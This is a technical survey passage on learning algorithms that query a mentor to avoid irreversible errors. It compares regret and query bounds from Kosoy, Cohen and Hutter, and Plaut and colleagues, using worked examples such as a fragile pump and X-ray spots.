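For each query, the learner draws two experts independently according to their weights. If the wrong experts hold a share x of the weight, following a single drawn expert fails with probability x, while following the better of the two fails with probability x². The difference, x(1 − x), is the variance of the experts' losses. Hedge's regret grows with the same variance, so the gain from drawing a second expert can cancel it, as in the original proof. Comparing two experts is therefore as useful as finding the best of all N,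 up to a constant factor. The paper also shows that the factor ln N is unavoidable.

The constants in this result are large. With perfect answers, a million rounds and a thousand experts, the explicit bound falls below that of plain Hedge only after about 93,000 queries. The result also assumes that errors are independent of the case being judged, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who always misjudges the same kind of post. The 2022 paper by Bhaskara and colleagues allows any B answers to be wrong, with regret proportional to √(B + 1), but its learner has to query in every round.

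### Seeing only the chosen action's result

Expert answers given before the learner acts can lose most of their value if the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, show that regret in this bandit setting is at least of order √(T − k) if the rewards of different actions can be correlated.

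In their example, the rewards of two actions rise and fall together, so the better one is only slightly ahead in any round and a query gains little. A learner that saw both rewards would notice the difference, but one that sees a single reward can't separate it from the fluctuations. The queries don't help either, because the rewards they lead to have the same distribution whichever action is better on average. If the actions' rewards are independent of each other, the T/k rate holds again, up to logarithms and a factor of N.

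### What the learner is compared with

All these bounds compare the learner with the best fixed expert, not with the oracle. In the moderation example, if the only "experts" are the two actions, the best fixed expert flags either every post or none. If 5% of posts are harmful, flagging none makes 50,000 errors in a million posts, so a learner that also makes 50,000 errors can have zero regret.

Classifiers that read each post are better experts to compare the learner with. If the best of a thousand classifiers errs on 3% of posts, the bound with 10,000 queries is 30,691 errors. Perfect reviewers who checked every post would make none, so the learner's regret relative to them can still grow linearly in T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reuse this analysis of Hedge for mentor queries but measure regret against the mentor.

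Asking at random times is also a poor safeguard against irreparable errors. With 10,000 queries in a million rounds, the learner has only a 1% chance of asking in any particular round, however dangerous a mistake in that round would be.

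## Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

A Bayesian agent can ask its mentor for help when a mistake would be dangerous, as long as its hypotheses include that danger. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about the environment or the mentor, and updates these probabilities after each observation to get a posterior. It can then ask for help when hypotheses that still have substantial posterior probability imply different actions.

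Suppose an agent controls a pump that earns 0.4 per round at normal speed. The pump is either sturdy or fragile, and the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. At high speed, a sturdy pump earns 1 per round, but a fragile one breaks and earns nothing from then on. An agent that can't ask a mentor and maximizes its expected reward chooses high speed, because the expected reward is 0.5 per round, and so it breaks the pump with probability 1/2.

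The agent can now ask a mentor who knows whether the pump is fragile or sturdy. If it is fragile, the mentor always runs it at normal speed. If it is sturdy, the mentor chooses high speed at random in 10% of rounds. One high-speed answer therefore proves that the pump is sturdy. A normal-speed answer is only weak evidence that it is fragile, since it multiplies the odds of "sturdy" by 0.9. The agent therefore needs a threshold at which it treats the pump as fragile and stops asking.

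| Give up when "sturdy" falls below | Most queries needed | Chance of giving up on a sturdy pump |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 11% |
| 1% | 44 | 0.97% |
| 0.1% | 66 | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 0.009% |

Each tenfold reduction in the chance of error takes about 22 more queries. Here the error only makes the agent too cautious, but a threshold can also fail dangerously. For example, a run of reassuring sensor readings could lead the agent to dismiss "fragile" when it is true.

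### Asking when an action might be a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an algorithm of this kind for N hypotheses and an environment with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment responds and how the mentor acts. The mentor must never enter a trap, that is, take an action that lowers the best long-run reward still achievable. In every state, it must also take an optimal action with probability above some ε.

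1. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, the agent draws a hypothesis from the posterior and follows the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would never take that action under some remaining hypothesis. If so, it asks, and the mentor acts in its place.
3. After each round, it updates the posterior and discards every hypothesis with a probability below η.

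In the pump example, an agent that draws "sturdy" would run the pump at high speed, but it asks the mentor because the mentor would never use high speed if the pump were fragile. An agent that draws "fragile" runs the pump at normal speed without asking.

The agent makes a limited number of queries because each one is informative. When it asks about an action, hypotheses with total probability at least η imply that the mentor never takes that action, and others with total probability at least η imply that the mentor takes it with probability above ε. The answer therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by order ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of queries is of order (ln N)/(ηε) as long as the agent doesn't discard the true hypothesis.

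As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, it takes no action on its own that the mentor would never take, so it can't enter a trap. Averaged over the prior, the probability that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). Lowering η therefore makes the agent safer but increases the number of queries. Together, the two expressions imply that an agent that makes k queries on average has a risk of order (N ln N)/(εk). With two hypotheses and ε = 0.1, this is about 14/k, or 1.4% for 1,000 queries, ignoring constants. The agent in the pump example reaches the same risk with about 40 queries. It needs fewer because the general bound assumes that every query provides only the minimum information.

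Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor γ per round, so that about T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter, and measures regret against the best policy for the true environment, followed from the start, so entering a trap counts in full. With η of order T^(−1/4), regret is of order T^(3/4), and the chance of making more than k queries is at most of order

T^(−1/4) + T^(1/4)/k.

For a million rounds, these rates give a regret of about 31,600 and a 4% chance of making more than 3,200 queries, again ignoring constants.

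The agent can do much better than its mentor. When the pump is sturdy, the mentor earns 0.46 per round on average, while the agent earns 1 once it knows this. An agent that asked in every round would have linear regret.

The constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on regret averaged over the prior is uninformative until T is at least 83 million, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. The bound for each individual hypothesis is a thousand times weaker and becomes informative only after about 8 × 10¹⁹ rounds. The agent must also know γ in advance. *More precise regret bound for DRL*, a forum post on the same method, likewise covers only a finite number of equally likely hypotheses and leaves other priors to later work.

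### Acting on the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be listed one after another. Each hypothesis is a world model that predicts observations and rewards from the entire history, so the agent may never see the same situation twice. The agent's caution depends on a number β between 0 and 1.

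1. The agent keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until together they have a probability above β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value in these models, where value is a discounted average of future rewards.
3. It draws a world model and a mentor policy from the posterior, and works out the mentor's value in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, it asks.
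4. It also asks if the worst-case value of every policy is zero.

In the pump example with β = 0.95, suppose the agent considers two equally likely mentors, one who always uses normal speed and one who always uses high speed. Both world models are plausible, so the worst-case value is 0 for high speed and 0.4 for normal speed. The agent asks only if it draws "sturdy" together with the high-speed mentor, which happens with probability 1/4, and the margin is below 0.6. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks in 7.5% of rounds at first. If the mentor then uses high speed and the pump survives, the agent uses high speed from then on. If the mentor uses normal speed, the agent concludes that the mentor always does and never asks again, even if the pump is sturdy.

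The choice of β matters if "fragile" starts with a probability of only 3%. The probability of "sturdy" alone then exceeds 95%, so an agent with β = 0.95 ignores the danger and uses high speed at once. An agent with β = 0.99 still considers the danger. For a given posterior, a higher β can only lower the worst-case value, which makes a query more likely.

Cohen and Hutter claim that the agent's probability of querying the mentor almost surely goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. This makes the number of queries sublinear but gives no rate. An agent that queries with probability 1/ln t in round t satisfies the claim, yet makes about 79,000 queries in a million rounds. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for agents in environments this general.

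They also prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time. But this result compares the agent and the mentor from the agent's current situation. As Plaut and colleagues point out, this means earlier errors, such as breaking the pump, don't count against the agent.

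A separate theorem covers safety. Take any event that has never happened, such as the pump breaking. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of a world model that matches the real world until the event and predicts zero reward ever after. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999.

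The proof relies on these two models making the same predictions until the event happens, so no evidence before then can favor the true model over the pessimistic one. The chance that the true model's posterior ever drops to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. With a high enough β, the pessimistic model therefore probably stays among those the agent considers. In that model, causing the event earns no reward, so the agent either prefers another action or asks the mentor.

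The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The agent's class only has to include the matching pessimistic model, which it does if the event is simple enough to compute. However, the mentor may still cause the event, and after that the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't also cause it.

### Acting alone only where plausible mentors agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops rewards and world models. Its agent has a prior only over the mentor's possible policies and tries to act as the mentor would. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, but this agent has only one attempt and never stops learning.

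The agent ranks the policies by posterior probability. It considers a policy only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns, and takes the action without asking the mentor with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

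In the pump example, suppose the mentor either always uses normal speed or uses high speed in 10% of rounds. The lowest probabilities under these two hypotheses are 90% for normal speed and 0% for high speed, so the agent runs the pump at normal speed in 90% of rounds and asks in the other 10%. With α = 0.01, it stops asking after 44 normal-speed answers, as in the first table, or as soon as it sees the mentor use high speed.

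The limit on queries applies to the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over an infinite run. Its expected value is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of actions and w is now the prior probability of the mentor's true policy. The sum of the probabilities themselves can still be infinite. Asking with probability t^(−0.4) in round t, for example, keeps the sum of cubes below 6 but leads to about 6,600 queries in a million rounds, and the number continues to grow. The bound does imply that the expected number of queries in T rounds is at most (A(24/w + 12))^(1/3) · T^(2/3)/α. For the pump, this is 493 T^(2/3), which exceeds T until T reaches 120 million, although the agent never needs more than 44 queries. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better dependence on α is possible.

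The probability that the agent ever stops considering the true policy is at most α/w. While it still considers that policy, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would, so it does nothing that the mentor would never do. Reducing α lowers the α/w bound proportionally but raises the bound on the number of queries by the same factor.

The protection is much weaker for events that the mentor would cause, but only rarely. In a round where the agent asks with probability q, any action can become up to 1 + q times as likely as under the mentor alone, because the mentor may choose it when asked. These factors multiply over many rounds. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the agent if it is unlikely enough under the mentor, provided the environment doesn't react to which of them chose an action. But for the pump with α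 = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, their bound gives no guarantee unless the mentor's probability of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^21,000.

In a simulation, the agent needed far fewer queries than the theory guarantees. It imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible policies. Clients leave if their recommendations clearly don't match these probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the agent made about 487 queries on average over 32,768 rounds, and no client left in any of 20 runs. On average, three-eighths of the rounds involve a request, so the agent asked for help with about 4% of requests. The theoretical bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although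 the sum can't exceed 32,768 over that many rounds.

In round 1,000 of one run, the policies the agent still considered plausible gave one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%. The agent cautiously used the lowest value, so it made that recommendation on its own with a probability of 11%.

### Trying an action out first

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner request roll-outs instead of asking what a mentor would do. Roll-outs are trial runs that show what happens after an action without committing the learner to it. They study how much of this help a learner needs and when to use it. In the pump example, a single roll-out at high speed is enough to show what high speed does, whereas a mentor might choose normal speed many times in a row.

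Roll-outs require a way to try actions without the real consequences, such as an accurate simulator. They can also take longer when an action's effect is less obvious. If rewards are noisy and an irreversible action lowers them by 0.1 per round, detecting the difference takes on the order of 100 observations. A bound that holds for all environments would have to allow for arbitrarily small differences. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound in this paper contains a parameter γ* that varies with the environment. Like Kosoy's bound, it also assumes a finite number of states and grows linearly with that number. In a finite environment, a learner with enough time can ask about every state, but it can't do this if situations never repeat exactly.

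### If the truth is not in the prior

The guarantees for all three Bayesian agents require the truth to be among their hypotheses. Suppose that the pump burns out only after twenty rounds in a row at high speed. The mentor uses high speed in 10% of rounds, so a run of twenty is extremely unlikely. An agent that considers only "sturdy" and "fragile" sees the mentor use high speed once, concludes with certainty that the pump is sturdy, and runs it at high speed until it burns out. Neither Kosoy's threshold nor extreme pessimism prevents this, because the agent's hypotheses don't include the correct one.

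The imitating agent avoids this error because it has no beliefs about the pump and only copies how often the mentor uses high speed. But it has the same weakness in its model of the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real person, and that assuming an exact match is unrealistic in many settings. They suggest that a close approximation may be enough but don't prove it.

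Cohen and Hutter include every world model that a computer program can simulate, so the true model is unlikely to be left out. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so most models get very little probability. A common choice gives a program of b bits a weight of about 2^(−b). If the mentor's policy takes 100 bits to describe, its weight w is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and limiting the imitating agent's failure probability to 1% requires α ≈ 8 × 10⁻³³. With two actions, the bound on the agent's queries then becomes informative only after about 10¹²⁸ rounds.

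Both papers propose starting with a period in which the mentor chooses every action, and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each answer rules out half of the remaining probability, 100 answers raise a weight of 2^(−100) to about 1. But if each alternative differs from the mentor in only one round, each answer rules out just one of them and the weight hardly changes. These initial rounds also count as queries. Because α has to be well below w, the designers must also estimate the prior weight of a policy they don't know, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

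### What the calculations require

Kosoy's agent has to update the probabilities of N hypotheses in every round and know the best policy for each one. This is practical when N is small, but 20 unknown yes-or-no properties give about a million hypotheses, and each further property doubles the number.

The pessimistic agent also has to plan for the worst case. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm evaluates every sequence of actions, observations and rewards over its planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 459 rounds. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is practical only for very simple model classes, and hope that approximations will preserve its safety.

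The imitating agent has the easiest task because it doesn't plan. In the restaurant simulation, the posterior splits into 12 separate calculations, one for each client and feature, so the agent can compute the probability of any of the half-million policies from 36 numbers. This shortcut doesn't work when the parts of a policy depend on one another. Plaut and colleagues avoid computing a posterior by assuming local generalization instead of a prior.

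## Avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor

An agent can decide when to ask without a prior if it can measure how similar its current situation is to those in which the mentor has already answered. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., ICML 2025) uses this idea to prove a safety guarantee. Over a long enough horizon, the agent avoids catastrophe almost as reliably as its mentor, while the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with fewer queries and a more general proof.

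### Survival as a product

Each round of the model has three steps.

1. An input arrives, described by n numbers.
2. The agent either takes an action of its own or queries the mentor. A query shows the mentor's action for this input, and the agent takes it.
3. The action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The payoff is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far.

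The product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving all T rounds. The rounds don't have to be independent, because each payoff is the chance of surviving that round given survival up to that point.

The payoffs are hidden because a real agent can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Hiding them also makes the guarantee stronger, because the payoffs can't influence the agent's behaviour, so a single algorithm satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

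Regret compares the agent's survival with the mentor's, so low regret doesn't show that the agent is safe if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a payoff of 0.99999 per round has only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds, so even an agent that causes a catastrophe immediately has a regret of less than 0.0001. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

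The ICML paper measures regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The JMLR paper subtracts the logarithms of these chances instead, as do the slides that Plaut and colleagues showed at ICML.

| Mentor's survival | Agent's survival | Difference of products | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 4.6 |

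The two measures are nearly equal when both chances are close to 1. The logarithm is stricter when survival is unlikely, and it can be infinite if a payoff is zero. The JMLR paper therefore assumes that every payoff is at least some constant μ₀ > 0, and its bound on this regret is proportional to 1/μ₀.

Both papers also bound the additive regret, which is the sum of the differences in payoff over all rounds. If the agent's payoff is never above the mentor's, the additive regret is at least as large as the difference of products. This holds for the same reason that the chance of at least one accident can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. A small additive regret therefore guarantees that the agent's chance of survival is at most slightly lower than the mentor's, even if some payoffs are zero.

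### Local generalization

The agent needs some reason to believe that an answer for one input applies to another. Local generalization provides it. For any two inputs x and x′, the assumption is that

|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If they are alike in density and location, they probably carry a similar risk of cancer. Suppose L is 0.01 per millimetre and the mentor chose to wait on the 3 mm spot. Waiting on the 3.1 mm spot is then at most 0.001 less safe than whatever the mentor would do.

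If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for inputs that record only the spot's size. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know the encoding or the value of L, but it must be able to compute the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant one.

The assumption requires two actions to be almost equally safe wherever the mentor switches from one to the other, because inputs on the two sides of the switch can be arbitrarily close. Suppose a bridge collapses under any truck heavier than 10 tonnes. A mentor who sends trucks across up to exactly 10 tonnes violates local generalization, because copying that answer for a slightly heavier truck would collapse the bridge. A mentor who diverts everything above 8 tonnes satisfies it with L = 0.5 per tonne, since every truck that would break the bridge is at least 2 tonnes heavier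 than any the mentor sends across. The assumption can therefore hold even where danger begins abruptly, provided the mentor leaves a safety margin.

Lipschitz continuity is a more common assumption in learning theory. Here it means that each action's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the mentor always chooses the safest action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization with a constant of 2L.

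### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization limits the harm from each error, but many small risks can still add up to near-certain catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose number of queries is sublinear in T has regret approaching 1 as T grows, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

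The proof divides the interval [0, 1] into equal sections and picks one of two actions at random, with equal probability, to be the safe one in each. The safe action has a payoff of 1, while the wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query therefore reveals nothing about any other section. In a section without queries, the agent can only guess, and it is wrong half the time on average.

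The number of sections has to lie between k and T. If there were k or fewer, the agent could query all of them. If there were T, one for each round, the sections would be so narrow that errors would hardly matter. For L = 1, even an agent that was always wrong would then survive with probability about 61% or more. The formal proof uses about √(kT) sections.

A rough calculation with averages suggests that, for a fixed budget, the danger is greatest with 2k sections. The arithmetic for L = 1, T = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000 is as follows.

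- Of the 20,000 sections, at least 10,000 receive no query. About 500,000 inputs fall in these.
- The agent chooses the wrong action for about 250,000 of them.
- A wrong action lowers the payoff by 1/40,000 in the middle of a section and by nothing at the edges, or 1/80,000 on average.
- The risks add up to 250,000/80,000 = 3.125, so the chance of survival is about e^(−3.125), or 4.4%.

This is an estimate, not a proven bound. The paper's proof uses looser constants, so it shows only that the agent's average chance of survival in this example is at most about 83%.

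In general, the estimate is e^(−LT/(32k)), which goes to zero whenever k grows more slowly than T. Convergence can be slow if L is small. With L = 0.01 and the same T and k, the agent would have about a 97% chance of surviving.

The construction works because the mentor may follow any pattern of safe actions across the sections, so earlier answers don't help to predict the next one. The class of possible mentor policies has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows with T. The positive results rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited dimension d. An adversary may choose the inputs when d is the Littlestone dimension, but it must be smooth when d is the VC dimension. These same conditions make ordinary online learning possible.

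### Acting only where the mentor has done the same nearby

The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner, such as Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

1. The online learner proposes an action for the current input.
2. The agent searches its record of earlier novelty queries for inputs where the mentor took the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If this distance is more than r, or if there is no such input, the agent makes a novelty query. It takes the mentor's action and adds the input and the answer to the record.
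4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. In each round, it also queries with a small fixed probability, whether or not the input is familiar. Only these random queries update the online learner.

Suppose each input is the size of a spot on a scale from 0 to 1, and r = 0.05. So far, the mentor has answered "wait" at 0.30 and "operate" at 0.62.

| Input | Proposed action | Nearest recorded input with that action | What the agent does |
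|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Wait | 0.30, at a distance of 0.03 | Waits |
| 0.33 | Operate | 0.62, at a distance of 0.29 | Asks |
| 0.45 | Wait | 0.30, at a distance of 0.15 | Asks |
| 0.60 | Operate | 0.62, at a distance of 0.02 | Operates |

The input 0.33 appears twice because familiarity depends on the action as well as the input. The agent has seen the mentor wait at a nearby input, but it has no nearby example of the mentor operating.

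The agent can still be wrong to wait at 0.33, for example if the mentor operates on every spot above 0.32. But the mentor chose to wait at 0.30, so by local generalization the mistake lowers the payoff by at most 0.03L. No action the agent takes on its own can lower the payoff by more than rL, however poor the online learner's proposal is.

Novelty queries don't update the online learner because they form a biased sample, concentrated on unusual inputs. Random queries represent all rounds equally, and the bound on mistakes depends on this.

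Hedge needs a finite list of policies, but the mentor's class may be infinite. The ICML paper replaces the class with a finite selection, called a cover, that contains a close match for every policy. Against a smooth adversary, the match may differ from the original policy on a small share of inputs. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, some policy in the cover matches the mentor on every input that occurs.

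The papers state their bounds for two actions. With more than two, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. The agent acts only if no copy would query the mentor and at least one predicts "yes". This multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of actions.

### Few mistakes with a small cost each

The agent loses nothing compared with the mentor in rounds where it takes the mentor's action. In every other round it loses at most rL, so

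additive regret ≤ (number of mistakes) × rL.

The JMLR algorithm makes about 31,600 random queries on average and sets r to 1/1,000 when T = 1,000,000, the inputs are one-dimensional and between 0 and 1, and the policy class has Littlestone dimension 1. As in label-efficient prediction, an online learner with k random queries makes at most dT/k mistakes on average, which is about 32 here. Each mistake lowers the payoff by at most L/1,000, so the regret is at most 0.032L.

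Neither part of the algorithm is safe by itself. Without the novelty check, any of the 32 mistakes could be fatal. Without the online learner, the agent could make an error of up to L/1,000 in nearly every round, for a total of up to 1,000L. With both, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/4) while the loss from each one shrinks like T^(−1/2), so their product shrinks like T^(−1/4) and regret is subconstant.

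The novelty queries also have to be limited. When the agent makes a novelty query even though its proposed action was right, the mentor confirms the action and the agent records it. Any later input within r of this one is then familiar for the same action, so for each action the inputs of these queries are more than r apart. At most about 1,000 such inputs fit between 0 and 1, which allows about 2,000 of these queries for two actions.

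The agent may also make novelty queries at inputs where the proposed action was wrong, and these inputs can lie close together. In the example, the agent may ask at 0.30, learn that the mentor waits, and ask again at 0.31 because the online learner proposes operating. This can happen only when the online learner makes a mistake, so it adds at most another 32 queries on average.

The JMLR paper presents this argument as a reduction that works for any online learner that chooses its action before seeing the answer. If the learner makes at most R mistakes with k queries, the agent's additive regret is at most rLR. Its expected number of queries is of order

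k + R + A · (D/r)^n,

where A is the number of actions and D is the largest distance between two inputs. The last term counts the novelty queries. It grows exponentially with the dimension n because the mentor's answers have to cover an n-dimensional space. Halving r doubles this term in one dimension but multiplies it by 1,024 in ten.

### Two sets of exponents

The papers choose their parameters as powers of T. The table omits constants, logarithms and factors such as d, L, D^n and 1/σ.

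| | ICML 2025 | JMLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Distance r | T^(−2/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(n+1)) |
| Mistakes | T^(1/(2n+1)) | T^(1/(2n+2)) |
| Regret | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |

The exponents differ mainly because the papers bound the number of mistakes differently. The ICML paper uses the analysis of Hedge with best-action queries, which gives a bound of order (T/k)² for k random queries in T rounds. The JMLR paper's bound is of order T/k because it uses realizability (the mentor's policy is in the class), which the Hedge analysis doesn't. With 100,000 random queries in a million rounds, the bound falls from order 100 to order 10.

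The JMLR paper uses the improvement to make fewer queries. It also uses a larger r, so its regret shrinks slightly more slowly as T grows. Here are the resulting numbers for T = 1,000,000, again without constants and other factors.

| Dimension n | Queries, ICML | Regret, ICML | Queries, JMLR | Regret, JMLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
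| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

In ten dimensions, both agents query in more than half of all rounds, and a regret of about 0.5 guarantees very little. They also have a loose standard for familiarity. If no two inputs are more than 1 apart, the JMLR agent treats an input as familiar when it is within 0.28 of a recorded one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

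The omitted factors change the comparison. For n = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, the ICML proof gives an explicit bound of about 2,960 mistakes, and the regret bound is 0.30L. The corresponding JMLR regret bound is 0.032L, with fewer than half as many queries. The ICML regret bound falls faster, but it takes more than 10²⁴ rounds to become smaller than the JMLR bound.

The guarantee is weaker against a smooth adversary because the JMLR regret bound then contains the factor d log T + 1/σ, where d is the VC dimension. With d = 1 and σ = 0.1, this factor is about 24 for a million rounds. It raises 0.032L to about 0.75L, even if the remaining constant is 1. If L is also 1, this hardly rules out a catastrophe.

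### Thresholds against a full adversary

The general results do not cover thresholds on an interval when an adversary chooses the inputs, because thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. The ICML paper covers this case with a separate algorithm for one-dimensional inputs. The algorithm requires that the line can be divided into at most K segments on which the mentor's action is constant, and a threshold needs only two.

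1. The agent divides the line into intervals of length 1/g, for some number g that it chooses in advance.
2. For an input in an interval without an earlier answer, it asks the mentor.
3. For any other input, it repeats an answer from the same interval.
4. Once it has used an interval for T/g rounds, it splits the interval in half. It then asks again if an input falls in a half without an answer.

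The agent makes at most (D + 4)g queries, and its regret is at most 2LKT/g². For example, for a threshold on inputs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, setting g = 10,000 limits the agent to 50,000 queries and its regret to 0.04L.

Mistakes happen only in intervals that contain a point where the mentor's action changes. If an adversary keeps choosing inputs near that point, the agent keeps halving the interval. The agent spends at most T/g rounds at each interval size, and the loss from a mistake falls from L/g to L/(2g), L/(4g) and so on. The total loss is therefore at most 2LT/g² for each point of change.

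An adversary that keeps choosing midpoints can still force errors, but with local generalization these errors become almost harmless as the inputs approach the threshold. A class of policies can therefore be learnable with a mentor even if it isn't learnable in the ordinary model. It is still unknown whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against a full adversary.

### How much depends on the assumptions

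The general algorithm must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the closest policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1% of inputs, the algorithm can make 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, so the regret bound with r = 1/1,000 rises to at least 10L. The novelty check still limits the harm from each mistake, but it no longer limits the total harm. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, which excludes a doctor who would treat the same case differently on two different days.

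Even with the right policy class, the computation can be impractical, because the agent has to update a weight for each policy in the cover. For a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, the ICML bound on the size of the cover against a smooth adversary is 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, but about 10⁵⁶ if it is 10. The interval algorithm avoids this problem and doesn't need to know the policy class, but it works only in one dimension.

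The guarantee also requires exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector for inputs unlike any seen before, which nobody knows how to build. The learner only makes more queries if the detector is too cautious, but if the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the harm in that round is no longer limited. Suppose the online learner proposes a wrong action 32 times, all on unfamiliar inputs where the mistake would be fatal. If the detector misses 1% of these inputs, the expected number of fatal errors is 0.32, ten times the regret bound for L = 1.

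The agent must also know the horizon T, because it uses T to set r and the number of random queries. The JMLR paper proposes the standard remedy of restarting the algorithm with longer and longer horizons. This works when regret only has to be sublinear, but not when it has to be subconstant, because the losses from the early, less cautious rounds do not shrink as the run gets longer.

The assumption of local generalization can't simply be dropped. The ICML paper shows this with an example in which the mentor takes one action inside a hidden interval and another everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. The inputs are uniformly random, and the class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2.

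Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely positions for the hidden interval. With 10,000 queries, the agent has at most a 10% chance of finding it. Over a million rounds, about ten inputs fall inside the interval. An agent that hasn't found the interval and always takes the usual action fails on the first of these inputs. If it tries the other action on some input, that input is almost certainly outside the interval. The agent's chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 90%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. As T grows, this chance approaches 100% for any sublinear number of queries.

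## Earning reward where errors are irreversible

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless. For example, a rover that never leaves its landing site won't crash, but it won't collect any samples. In their 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues therefore extend the guarantee to cover reward as well as survival. They use a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent whose actions affect its later situations.

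An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The state replaces the input of the earlier models, but the agent now influences which states it faces.

In a communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, so after a bad decision it loses only the time needed to return. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study the general case, a multichain MDP, which may contain regions that the agent can't leave, or can't re-enter after leaving. One of their examples is an agent that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) divides the task into two parts, reaching the best region and performing well inside it.

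Yu and Heidt's algorithms learn the best policy for a multichain MDP, but they need to know in advance which states each action can lead to. They may also need data from several runs, because a single run can miss important parts of the environment. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' model doesn't know the transition function, has only one run with no restart after an error, and can get information only from a mentor.

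### Comparing two separate runs

Regret in this model is the mentor's expected total reward over T rounds minus the agent's, where each acts in a separate run from the same starting state.

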